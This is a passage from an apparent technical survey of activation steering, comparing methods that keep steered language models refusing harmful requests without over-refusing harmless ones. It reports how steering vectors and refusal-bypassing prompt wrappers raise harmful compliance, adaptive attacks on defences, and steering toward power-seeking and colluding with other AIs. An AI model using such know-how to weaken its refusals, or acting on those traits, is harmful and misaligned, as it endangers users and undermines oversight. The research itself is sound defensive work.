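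Side effects are also common outside safety tests. In Ong and colleagues' survey of 67 behaviours, steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. Steering along random directions barely changed the scores, so the general disruption of adding a vector doesn't explain these side effects.

Refusal of harmful requests is the protected behaviour that researchers have studied most. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. When harmful requests were plainly worded, steering usually changed the share that a model answered by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests came in simple wrappers designed to get around refusals, some vectors raised that share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

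Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction r, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Steering vectors tended to raise harmful compliance if they pointed away from r and lower it if they pointed toward r. The cosine with r explained 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in this effect in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest model. These figures come from the type of wrapper that showed the clearest effect, and the reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model.

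Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. They tested about 50 vectors per model, mostly on ordinary requests, and the two studies share only one model. The cosine may matter mainly when a prompt has already brought the model close to complying.

Steering can also fail by making a model refuse too much. A vector that pointed toward r made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so a useful method has to keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

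### Removing the refusal direction

The obvious way to protect refusal is to subtract the part of the steering vector v that lies along the refusal direction r, which makes v perpendicular to r. Li and colleagues did this for all their vectors, and it reduced the average change in harmful compliance by 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. These reductions are surprisingly small, given that the cosine between v and r explained more than 85% of the variation. If the part along r had caused most of the change, subtracting it should have removed most of the change. The cosine probably predicts the change mostly because it correlates with something else in these vectors that affects refusal.

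The formula for side effects helps explain the result. A small edit v changes refusal by g · v, where g is the gradient of refusal at that activation. The subtraction only sets v · r to zero, so the edit can still change refusal. For example, if r = (1, 0), g = (1, 1) and v = (−1, −2), the edit changes refusal by −3. After the subtraction, v is (0, −2) and the change is still −2.

Refusal also depends on more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control safety-trained refusal in Qwen2.5 3B, but that several distinct directions work about equally well. Protecting one of them leaves the others unprotected, and none fully covers refusal in general contexts. Li and colleagues also point out that later layers can recreate a component that the edit left out, because those layers aren't linear.

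### Learning what to remove

Instead of choosing the direction in advance, one can search for the one whose removal best restores refusals. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use the same subtraction with a learned direction r̂, and rescale the result to the length of v. They train r̂ separately for each steering vector, using three losses:

- **Safety.** On harmful prompts, how far the probability of typical refusal words falls below the unsteered model's.
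- **Effect.** On prompts that call for the steered behaviour, how far the output differs from that of the original steering vector.
- **False refusal.** On harmless prompts, how far the probability of refusal words rises above the unsteered model's.

The method, CAST, minimises the safety loss while keeping the other two below fixed limits. After each step, the weight of each limited loss changes by

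λ ← max(0, λ + η·(loss − limit))

where η is a step size. Refusal is what CAST improves here, and the steering effect is what it protects. One could equally put the floor under refusal, but then the search would have no reason to go beyond it.

Li and Kasneci steered three models toward corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows harmful compliance in percent, first averaged over behaviours and seven kinds of prompt, then for the worst combination:

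| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5, 43.5 | 9.0, 20.6 | 1.5, 4.7 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0, 63.5 | 26.8, 59.5 | 12.5, 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6, 61.4 | 18.8, 35.9 | 10.8, 51.4 |
| CAST | 15.7, 29.5 | 7.5, 20.3 | 2.3, 8.3 |

CAST brought average harmful compliance below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and within a point of it on Llama. The improvement extended to three kinds of attack absent from the training data. The vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of their original effect on the three models, in the order of the table. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

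An experiment on Llama with the corrigibility vector shows what the limits contribute. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the behaviour score is out of 10:

| Version | Harmful compliance | Behaviour score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| CAST, both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
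| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without limits, the search makes the model safe by making it refuse half of the harmless prompts. The limits prevent this, but harmful compliance is about two points higher than without them.

CAST's success shows that a safer steering vector with the same effect exists, but not that the safety cost sits in a separable part of the original vector, as Li and Kasneci conclude. Removing one learned direction from a steering vector v and restoring its length can produce any vector of that length less than 90 degrees from v. For any direction w in that range, the difference between v and its projection onto w is perpendicular to w, so removing that difference from v leaves a vector along w. CAST is therefore in effect a search for a new steering vector in half of the activation space. Removing two, four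 or eight directions gives access to no additional vectors, which explains why it brought no clear benefit.

The search may stop at a solution that isn't the best one or that slightly breaks a limit, and its safety loss is based only on refusal words in the first four tokens. The measured drop in harmful compliance is therefore stronger evidence than the optimisation itself.

### Matching two reference models

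Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, search for a new vector more openly. They start from the ordinary steering vector v_A and adjust a copy, v, so that the model behaves as if steered on one set of prompts and as if unsteered on another:

loss = ‖z(v) − z(v_A)‖² on prompts for target A + λ·‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on harmful prompts

Here z is the last token's activation at a later layer when the vector in brackets is added at the steered layer. After every step, OPIUM rescales v to the length of v_A. The search needs only 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes.

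Because λ is fixed, the objective is a weighted sum, so a large enough improvement in the match on target A can outweigh a worse match on harmful prompts, and no constraint enforces a chosen level of safety. OPIUM still worked well in the main test. Steering Qwen2.5 7B toward corrigibility without OPIUM raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%, while OPIUM's vector kept the gain in corrigibility and brought harmful compliance below the unsteered level. The test measured corrigibility as the probability of the right multiple-choice answer, so it doesn't cover corrigibility in free text.

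A second test reversed the roles, with refusal as the target and harmless requests as the thing to protect:

| Model | Version | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| | Refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| | OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| | Refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| | OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

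On Qwen, OPIUM restored answers to harmless requests but removed nearly three quarters of the safety gain. The remaining gain is 5 points, not much more than the 3.8-point gap between the two tests' figures for the same unsteered model. On Llama, OPIUM recovered less than half of the lost answers and removed half of the safety gain.

The two reference models can also provide incompatible targets. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of steering a model to write in another language. A safe refusal should then be in that language too, but the unsteered reference refuses in English, which pulls the vector back toward English.

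Changing the model can also make ordinary steering vectors less harmful. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the small neural network in the steered layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. They train the replacement to respond to steering toward corrigibility, to keep the original model's answers to harmful requests under that steering, and to match the original without steering. They then freeze it and compute steering vectors in the usual ways. For vectors trained on corrigibility alone, harmful compliance on three safety datasets not used in training fell from 42.5% to 14.4% on Gemma 3 4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% on Gemma 3 12B. The method loses one advantage of steering because it changes the model's weights, and the study covers only one target.

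### Leaving harmless prompts unchanged

A fixed vector moves every activation equally, so the same push that makes a model refuse a harmful request also acts on a cookery question. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the push depend on the activation:

h' = h + a·Δ̃P·h

The matrix P removes every direction in which activations from harmless prompts lie, so P·h and the edit are both zero for those prompts. The directions that P keeps form the null space of the harmless activations. Linear regression fits the matrix Δ̃ so that Δ̃P·h is as close as possible to the refusal direction r for harmful prompts.

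For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, and the third is always 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. P keeps only the third coordinate, and Δ̃ turns (0, 0, 2) into r. Steering then adds nothing to the activations of a harmless prompt, r to those of a harmful one, and half of r to those of a prompt whose third coordinate is 1.

The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model withstood, followed by its average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness. The prompts were of seven kinds, all designed to get around refusals.

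| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0, 67.1 | 100.0, 29.1 | 91.9, 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6, 77.6 | 100.0, 19.7 | 97.3, 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7, 63.8 | 99.4, 2.4 | 98.2, 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the refusal vector's protection and lost at most 1.7 points of usefulness. It did worst against one kind of attack on Llama, stopping 63% of attempts.

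The guarantee for harmless prompts is exact only if their activations leave some directions unused. With enough real prompts, they rarely do, so Sheng and colleagues treat the least active directions as empty, which makes the push on harmless prompts small instead of zero. The guarantee also covers only the last token of each prompt they sampled. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that also take images, and reports that ordinary performance dropped slightly when the null space was computed from too few harmless examples.

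The constraint can also prevent steering on some harmful prompts. Because the edit is linear and is zero for harmless activations, it is also zero for any linear combination of them. A harmful prompt whose activation resembles such a combination would get no push toward refusal.

### Protecting attention

Steering can make a model ignore information in its prompt. In one example, a model steered toward power-seeking wrote that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) traces such failures to attention.

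Each attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token so far. The dot products of q with the keys determine how much attention each token gets. Some methods steer by adding a vector v to the query. The gap between the scores of tokens i and j then changes by

a·v · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √m

where m is the number of coordinates in a key. Only these gaps affect attention. In ordinary text of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention, and steering moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest.

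Making v perpendicular to all differences between keys would protect attention completely, but the steering would have no effect, because a query acts only through those differences. Luo and colleagues tried a partial version modelled on AlphaSteer, but removing the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation between keys eliminated most of the steering.

Their method, SKOP, protects less by considering only differences between a focus token and a non-focus token. It finds the few directions that account for 90% of these differences' total squared length and removes those directions from v. Attention can still shift among the focus tokens. SKOP applies this correction only to the 20% of heads where steering disturbs focus most.

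Ordinary query steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and instruction following from 59.6% to 26.6%, while SKOP cut it only to 55.5%. SKOP also kept at least 94% of the gain from steering for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens while following a steered formatting rule, it succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

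SKOP protects attention on average over a sample of ordinary tasks, but doesn't guarantee protection for any particular prompt. It also depends on changing only the query. Adding a vector to the activation h changes queries, keys and everything else that later steps compute from h, so the formula above then describes only part of the effect.

### The smallest expected disturbance

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* reverses the constraint. Its method, COAST, fixes how closely the steered activation must align with the target, and among all activations that meet this requirement it picks the one that disturbs everything else least. With the activation h, the target direction d and the new activation x all scaled to length 1, the problem is

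minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to d · x = c and ‖x‖ = 1

where c is the required cosine. The matrix Σ is the average of h·hᵀ over activations from ordinary text. It resembles a covariance matrix, but the average activation isn't subtracted first. The quantity to minimise is the average squared dot product between the edit and an ordinary activation, so edits are cheap in directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

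In a two-coordinate example that ignores the length requirement, Σ penalizes movement along the first coordinate four times as heavily as movement along the second. The target direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the edit must move 1 unit along it. Moving straight in that direction gives a penalty of 2.5, while the edit with the lowest penalty, (0.28, 1.13), is longer but gives only 1.6. If Σ penalizes all directions equally, COAST gives the same answer as rotating h straight toward d.

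That plain rotation is therefore the right comparison, and COAST barely improved on it. In tests that steered four models away from refusing, COAST's success rate, averaged over steering strengths, was 0.2 to 2.1 points higher than rotation's on three models and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. Accuracy on general tests differed by at most 0.3 points. COAST's much larger advantage over plain addition, up to 20 points of accuracy at equal success, must come mostly from preserving the activation's length, which rotation also does. COAST slowed generation only slightly, by 0.9 to 4% compared with the unsteered model.

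The paper also shows that accuracy falls as the disturbance measure rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six tests. Steering strength may explain most of this correlation, because stronger steering lowers accuracy and raises almost any measure of disturbance.

An idealised version of COAST, with infinitely small steps, provably reaches the least disturbing activation. This guarantee concerns average disturbance and does not limit the damage to any particular behaviour. Refusals are rare in ordinary text, so Σ may assign only a small penalty to disturbing the directions that control them. The framework allows extra weight on chosen directions, but using it would again require knowing which ones to protect.

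### Correcting only when a limit is broken

The remaining method checks its limits at every token. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train small neural networks b₁ to b_K on activations from safe and unsafe answers. Each one outputs a number that should be positive when an activation is safe in one respect, such as privacy or violence. BarrierSteer merges them into a single limit:

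B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln(Σ exp(−κ·b_k(h)))

This is a smooth version of the minimum. With κ = 10 and two outputs of 0.5 and 0.1, B is 0.098. B never exceeds the smallest output, so if B is positive, every individual limit holds. It is also at most ln(K)/κ below the smallest output, so merging the limits makes them only slightly stricter.

Let u be the change in the activation since the previous token. BarrierSteer requires

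∇B · u + α·B ≥ 0

where ∇B is the gradient of B at h, and α sets how fast the model must return to the safe side. If the condition holds, the activation stays as it is. If the left side falls short by s, the smallest sufficient correction is

h' = h + s·∇B / ‖∇B‖²

Calculating the correction directly takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for an earlier method that searches for it. Like PCGrad, the direct method acts only when there is a conflict, but it also scales the correction to the size of the violation.

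On four models, BarrierSteer lowered harmful compliance under nine kinds of attack from 6–51% to 0–1.3%. The harmful requests in the test were new, but the kinds of attack had also appeared in training. Against an attack that adapts to the defence, harmful compliance ranged from 1.6% on Llama 2 7B to 53% on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 70% for Gemma without steering. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0% on Qwen2 1.5B. Several other steering methods caused a similar drop on that model.

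The researchers trained 14 limits separately, each on a different category of harm, and then merged them. Qwen2 1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test prompts without steering, 4.7% on average with one limit, and 0.9% with all 14 merged. When linear probes replaced the neural networks, the rate with the merged limit was 2.9%.

The choice of rate α reintroduces a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on the same model cut compliance under the adaptive attack from 24.8% to 2.7%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered performance on general knowledge from 55.7% to 37.8%. Setting a floor on a learned score still requires choosing how much usefulness to give up, because the score also flags many harmless activations.

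Tran and colleagues prove that the correction keeps a safe activation safe and gradually brings an unsafe one back. If B is −1 and α is 0.01, as in the main tests, the condition requires a predicted rise of only 0.01 in that step, and the model keeps writing while the activation is still unsafe. The proof also treats the activations of successive tokens as points on a smooth path, but a new word can change them abruptly.

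The main limitation is that the theorem is about B, which is a probe trained on whole answers labelled safe or unsafe. Every token of an unsafe answer therefore counted as unsafe, including the harmless ones. If B fails to detect a kind of harm, an activation can satisfy the limit while the text is dangerous. Steering also moves activations into regions where the probe had little training data, and a probe can detect a behaviour well yet give the wrong direction for steering. The gap between the results for familiar and adaptive attacks probably measures this problem. Finding the harm that gets through requires judging the text itself, using requests and attacks that were not used to train the probe.

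## Applying different targets at different tokens and layers

BarrierSteer corrects only the tokens that break a limit. Steering selectively could also help when targets conflict, because two steering vectors cancel directly only where both are added to the same activation. If the targets depend on different parts of the text, each vector could be added only at the tokens relevant to its target.

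Take the earlier example again, with two directions u₁ and u₂ at a cosine of −0.45 and strengths of 2.8 and 1. Adding both vectors at every token moves each activation 2.35 along u₁ and −0.26 along u₂. Now let the first vector act only at one token and the second only at the next:

| Edit | Along u₁ | Along u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1, first vector only | 2.80 | −1.26 |
| Token 2, second vector only | −0.45 | 1.00 |

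The first vector still pushes token 1 away from the second target, so separation helps only if that token matters little to the second target. If a share p of the second target's result depends on token 2 and the rest on token 1, that target's net gain is 1.00·p − 1.26·(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 0.56. If both targets depend on the same tokens, the edits can't be separated by token. Attention also carries each edit to later tokens, where the two can still interact.

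### How MAT-Steer chooses tokens

MAT-Steer, the method that Nguyen and colleagues illustrated with the immigration question, learns which tokens to steer for which target. For each target k it trains a steering vector vₖ and a gate

Gₖ(h) = σ(wₖ · h + bₖ)

where the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate is a linear probe whose output sets the strength of the vector:

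h' = h + G₁(h)·v₁ + G₂(h)·v₂ + …

MAT-Steer then rescales h' to the original length of h. In the immigration question, the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly shut at "the". MAT-Steer applies all the vectors at one layer, layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, and only to prompt tokens. This changes the answer because the answer's tokens attend to the edited ones.

The training data for each target are activations from good and bad answers, such as truthful and untruthful ones. Training adjusts the vectors and gates to reduce the sum of four terms:

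- **Distribution matching.** This term, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the edited bad activations still differ from the good ones. It uses a similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/8), which is 1 for identical activations and falls toward 0 with distance. The term is the average similarity within the good set, plus the average within the edited bad set, minus twice the average between the sets. It is zero if the two distributions match. It takes their spread into account as well as their means, and the good and bad answers need not come in pairs.
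- **Protection of good activations.** The squared gate values on good activations, which discourage edits where a target is already met.
- **Sparsity.** The gate values on bad activations, so that a gate opens only where this improves the match enough to be worth the penalty.
- **Overlap.** The squared cosine between every two steering vectors, which pushes them toward being perpendicular without forcing them to be.

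The sparsity term is meant to limit how many vectors act on one token, but it applies to each gate only on examples for that gate's target. It makes each gate open less but doesn't directly stop two gates from opening at the same token.

### What the gates achieve

Nguyen and colleagues trained MAT-Steer for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias together, then tested each target on its own set of multiple-choice questions. These are the accuracies on Llama 3.1 8B for MAT-Steer, DPO fine-tuning and LITO, an earlier steering method.

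| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen (toxicity) | BBQ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| DPO | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

Scores on all three targets rose by 8 to 12 points. When the researchers added a fourth task, a set of science questions, accuracy on the first three fell by 0.32 points on average, compared with 1.12 for LITO and 2.74 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, each question tests only one target, so a model could do well on all three sets without ever writing an answer that is truthful, inoffensive and unbiased at once.

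The gates do seem to respond selectively to their targets. On 100 toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14. On 100 neutral sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12. These averages cover the easy case, in which only one target needs attention. They don't show how often two gates open in the harder case of a token like "harmed", which may matter for both bias and helpfulness.

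Removing one part of the method at a time shows how much each contributes to accuracy on TruthfulQA. Accuracy falls by 4.57 points without the protection of good activations, 3.86 without sparsity, 2.25 without the overlap penalty and 2.06 without the rescaling. Deciding where to steer therefore mattered more than making the vectors perpendicular, which fits the mixed record of orthogonalisation. But the test set has only about 400 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. It also measures only truthfulness, while the overlap penalty is meant to protect the other targets too.

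A direct comparison of ways to choose tokens would be stronger evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues report one. In their results, the learned gates scored higher than steering every token, only the last token, or random tokens. But their table seems to mix two models, because the unsteered scores are those of Qwen2.5 7B and the MAT-Steer scores are those of Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the three scores for steering every token are also identical to those of inference-time intervention on Qwen, so that row may describe a different method rather than MAT-Steer with its gates held open.

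The tests on free text are even less informative about balance. On HelpSteer, MAT-Steer's answers beat LITO's in 55.8% of comparisons and inference-time intervention's in 71.6%. A win means a higher average over five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An answer rated 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0 averages 3.0 and beats one rated 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, which averages 2.8, so a method can win despite scoring badly on one target. The average also seems to count verbosity in an answer's favour, whereas Jiang and colleagues and Ghasemi and colleagues later counted it as a fault. MAT-Steer's lead over fine-tuning grew by 5.65 points as the attributes increased from one to four, but this lead was measured with the same average.

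### A gate without training

A gate can also be a simple threshold. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a linear probe to separate honest from dishonest answers, using 50 scenarios in which a model has to report its own mistake. Let û be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and m the point along it where the probe's verdict changes. A token with h · û above m stays as it is. A token below m moves to a fixed position s, typical of honest answers:

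h' = h + (s − h · û)·û

A second version reflects the token across m, so tokens that are only slightly on the wrong side barely move.

When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to deflect questions about its mistake, these two methods and uniform addition all restored much of the lost honesty, with similar coherence. However, uniform addition damaged general abilities the most, and in conversations of five to ten turns it also made the model repeat itself much more.

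These tests each used a single target, so they can't show whether thresholds reduce conflict between targets. But they support the idea behind gating, since editing fewer tokens preserved more of what the steering wasn't meant to change. ORBIT applies a similar rule to several targets by setting its gate to zero for any target that the activation already points toward.

### One layer for each target

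Placing vectors at different layers separates them less than placing them at different tokens. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a vector added at layer 11 is still part of the activation at layer 15, along with any changes it caused in the outputs of the layers in between. If it didn't change those outputs, adding one vector at layer 11 and another at layer 15 would have the same result as adding both at layer 15. The main advantage of using different layers is that each vector can be added where it works best.

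An early test favoured steering different behaviours at separate layers. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: myopia (preferring rewards sooner), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They first merged all five into one vector at layer 15. They tried the sum and the average, with tuned or equal strengths, and both added and subtracted the result. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, and one version that should have lowered it raised it instead. None of the merged vectors had much effect on wealth-seeking.

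The researchers then added the five vectors at layers 11 to 15, one per layer. Myopia and wealth-seeking now responded about as well as when steered alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically, and small strengths moved agreeableness the wrong way. Sycophancy didn't respond, but it hadn't responded when steered alone either. The comparison is somewhat biased toward separate layers, because the researchers tried 81 overall strengths for them and only a few fixed settings for the merged vectors.

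Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested layers that are much further apart. They steered four Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters to answer in another language while also either being concise or complying with harmful requests. The language vector worked best early in the network, and the concision and compliance vectors worked best near the middle, so in Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the other two.

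Their score is the harmonic mean of the separate measures, so one low measure reduces it sharply. If an answer scores 0.9 for both language and relevance but 0.1 for conciseness, the ordinary mean is 0.63 and the harmonic mean is 0.25. Steering toward language and compliance together scored higher on average than a prompt that asked for both, in all four models. Steering toward language and conciseness generally scored lower than prompting, and the results varied widely between languages.

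Kang and colleagues suggest that language and conciseness combine less well because their vectors overlap slightly at late layers. That explanation is weak because the overlap is small and positive, which should help both targets, and it appears later than the layers they steered. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is how well prompting works for each target. Models often refuse a prompt that asks them to comply with a harmful request, so that baseline is easy to beat, whereas asking for a short answer usually works. Steering toward all three targets also beat prompting, even though conciseness and compliance shared a layer, so this success doesn't depend on giving every target its own layer.

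### Choosing layers while the model writes

The best layer for a target may change during an answer. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* therefore combines a layer chosen in advance with one chosen for each prompt, where that prompt shifts the activations most. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, go further and choose again at every token:

1. At each layer, compute the cosine between the activation and each target's vector, averaged over the last 32 tokens.
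2. Subtract the average cosine for that layer and target since the start of the prompt.
3. Subtract the mean of the other targets' values at the same layer. The result is high where the layer currently favours this target over the others.
4. Give the layer with the highest value to its target, and continue down the list until each target has one layer of its own.

This applies only while the model writes its answer. On the prompt, SYNC adds the average of all the vectors at every layer.

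The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B toward four risky behaviours together, and separately toward three others: evil, hallucination and sycophancy. They measured each target by how steeply a judge's score, from 1 to 5, rose with the steering strength. These are the slopes for the first group on Llama, with mean-difference vectors:

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Accepting harmful changes to its goals | Colluding with other AIs |
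|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the vectors, one layer | 0.026 | −0.001 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| Separate layers, chosen in advance | 0.216 | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| SYNC | 0.365 | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.144 |

SYNC had the steepest slope in 21 of 28 cases across both models, both groups and two ways of making vectors. Its slope was steeper than both alternatives by a statistically significant margin in 15 cases.

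Little of this success comes from choosing layers during generation. When Wicaksana and colleagues fixed SYNC's layers in advance but kept its treatment of the prompt, most of the gain remained. Compared with fixed layers, choosing layers at every token raised the slopes significantly in only one of four combinations of model and vector type. SYNC also edits every layer on the prompt, so its total edit is much larger than the other methods', and the researchers report no coherence score to show how much this degrades the text.

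The baseline with layers chosen in advance may be weak as well. The selection procedure put three of the four vectors in the table at layers 0, 4 and 5 of Llama, although Raj found that layers 12 to 16 work best in that model. SYNC can also have almost no effect on a target. With mean-difference vectors on Mistral, its slope for sycophancy was −0.014, compared with 0.299 for separate fixed layers and 0.154 for the average.

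In the same results, steering at separate fixed layers gave a steeper slope than the averaged vector in 11 of 14 cases on Llama but only 6 of 14 on Mistral. Even the Llama result may be due to stronger steering, because averaging four vectors applies only a quarter of each target's vector, while using separate layers applies each vector in full.

### Why some studies find incoherent text

In the writing-preference experiments by Subbiah and colleagues, by contrast, applying two vectors at different layers often made the text incoherent. The steering strengths explain much of the disagreement. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector alone, so one vector may already bring the text close to their coherence limit of 75, and adding a second at full strength easily pushes it past that limit.

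Their data also contain a comparison at nearly equal strength. The "orthogonalised" and "different layers" methods differed only when two traits had the same best layer. In those cases, the "orthogonalised" method added both vectors at that layer, while the "different layers" method moved one of them down a layer. Separating the vectors raised average coherence by about 4 points on Qwen and lowered it by about 8 on Llama. Both methods stayed far below the limit on both models, so the strengths were probably the main problem.

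Kang and colleagues also seem to have added shorter vectors than Subbiah and colleagues did. Kang and colleagues' vectors had lengths of 4 and 6 on Llama 3.1 8B. Subbiah and colleagues searched strengths that correspond to average lengths of about 2 to 11 at layer 16 and 4 to 22 at layer 20.

Differences between models explain less, because all three recent studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and results were good in some and bad in others. The choice of traits probably matters more. On that model, Kang and colleagues steered conciseness and compliance at the same layer and strength, but the two traits combined differently with language.

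The tests also differ in whether they could detect incoherence. Van der Weij and colleagues had the model answer each question with a single token, which is too short to reveal incoherent text. They found, however, that steering at an overall strength of 1 lowered the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text by only a few percentage points.

Steering strength may not be the only cause of incoherence. When Hoppe and colleagues steered three personality traits at separate layers, perplexity rose from 9.95 to 27.16 with vectors trained separately, but only to 14.54 with vectors trained in sequence, each on activations that the earlier ones had already shifted. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreeableness fell from 4.00 to 3.61 with the separately trained vectors and to 2.62 with the sequentially trained ones. Vectors that act at separate layers may therefore need to be trained with the earlier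 ones already applied.

### Conflict in individual attention heads

A layer contains many attention heads, and targets may conflict in some of them and not in others. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for such differences in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each head, they computed the gradients of a safety loss and a general-knowledge loss with respect to the weights that produce the head's queries. They also switched each head off and measured how much this changed accuracy and refusals. Their conflict score is

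C = (1 − c)/2 · exp(r_general − r_safety)

where c is the cosine between the two gradients, and each r ranks the head from 0 to 1 by how much switching it off matters for general knowledge or for safety.

They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, changing only a quarter of the heads at a time. The table gives the average score on four tests of general ability, followed by the average on three tests of safety:

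| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1, 67.2 | 76.9, 57.3 | 35.5, 50.1 |
| All | 36.8, 90.6 | 49.9, 88.7 | 26.1, 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8, 94.4 | 70.5, 78.6 | 30.9, 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0, 91.8 | 54.8, 77.3 | 19.3, 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3, 92.6 | 73.3, 81.5 | 32.5, 65.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 62.0, 91.4 | 55.7, 77.3 | 34.9, 68.6 |
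| Lowest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 64.8, 89.7 | 74.2, 80.4 | 36.5, 65.4 |

Training the highest-conflict heads reduced general ability by 10 to 22 points, while training the lowest-conflict heads reduced it by 3 to 5. Both choices improved safety by similar amounts on Llama and Qwen, but on Mistral training the lowest-conflict heads improved it less. Avoiding the highest-conflict heads therefore prevents much of the loss in general ability. On Qwen, the choice of heads mattered far more than the gradient rule, because PCGrad recovered less than one point when applied to the highest-conflict heads. On Mistral, PCGrad removed nearly all of the loss. Part of PCGrad's benefit may come from using gradients from general-knowledge questions, since the plain training had no objective for general ability.

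The score depends on more than how much the gradients conflict. If two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the first factor stays close to 0.5, while the second can vary more than sevenfold, from 0.37 to 2.7. A head can score high mainly because general knowledge depends on it and safety doesn't. Cai and colleagues found that the product predicted the losses more reliably than either factor alone, which is consistent with gradient angles being poor predictors in other work.

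These experiments changed weights rather than steering activations. A steering method could use the same kind of map to add each vector only in heads where it does little harm to the other targets, much as SKOP corrects only the fifth of heads where steering disturbs attention most. The map would be slow to make, since the measurements took about a minute per head, or some 17 hours for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The heads would also have to be measured again for new targets, because the pattern of conflict changed when Cai and colleagues measured it with questions from a different domain.

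## What Pareto-optimal steering means and how close methods come

One setting dominates another if it does at least as well on every target and better on at least one. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other available setting dominates it. The available settings depend on the family of edits, such as two vectors added at layer 14 with strengths between 0 and 5. Changing the family of edits, the model, the prompts or the scores can make a Pareto-optimal setting a dominated one.

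Pareto optimality can also be easy to achieve. The unsteered model usually has the best general ability of any setting in a sweep, so a steering strength of zero is normally Pareto-optimal. Adding more scores makes it less likely that one setting dominates another. If 100 settings had random, independent scores, about 5 would be Pareto-optimal on average with two scores, and about 59 with six.

### Three different claims

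Papers use "Pareto-optimal" for at least three claims, which need different evidence:

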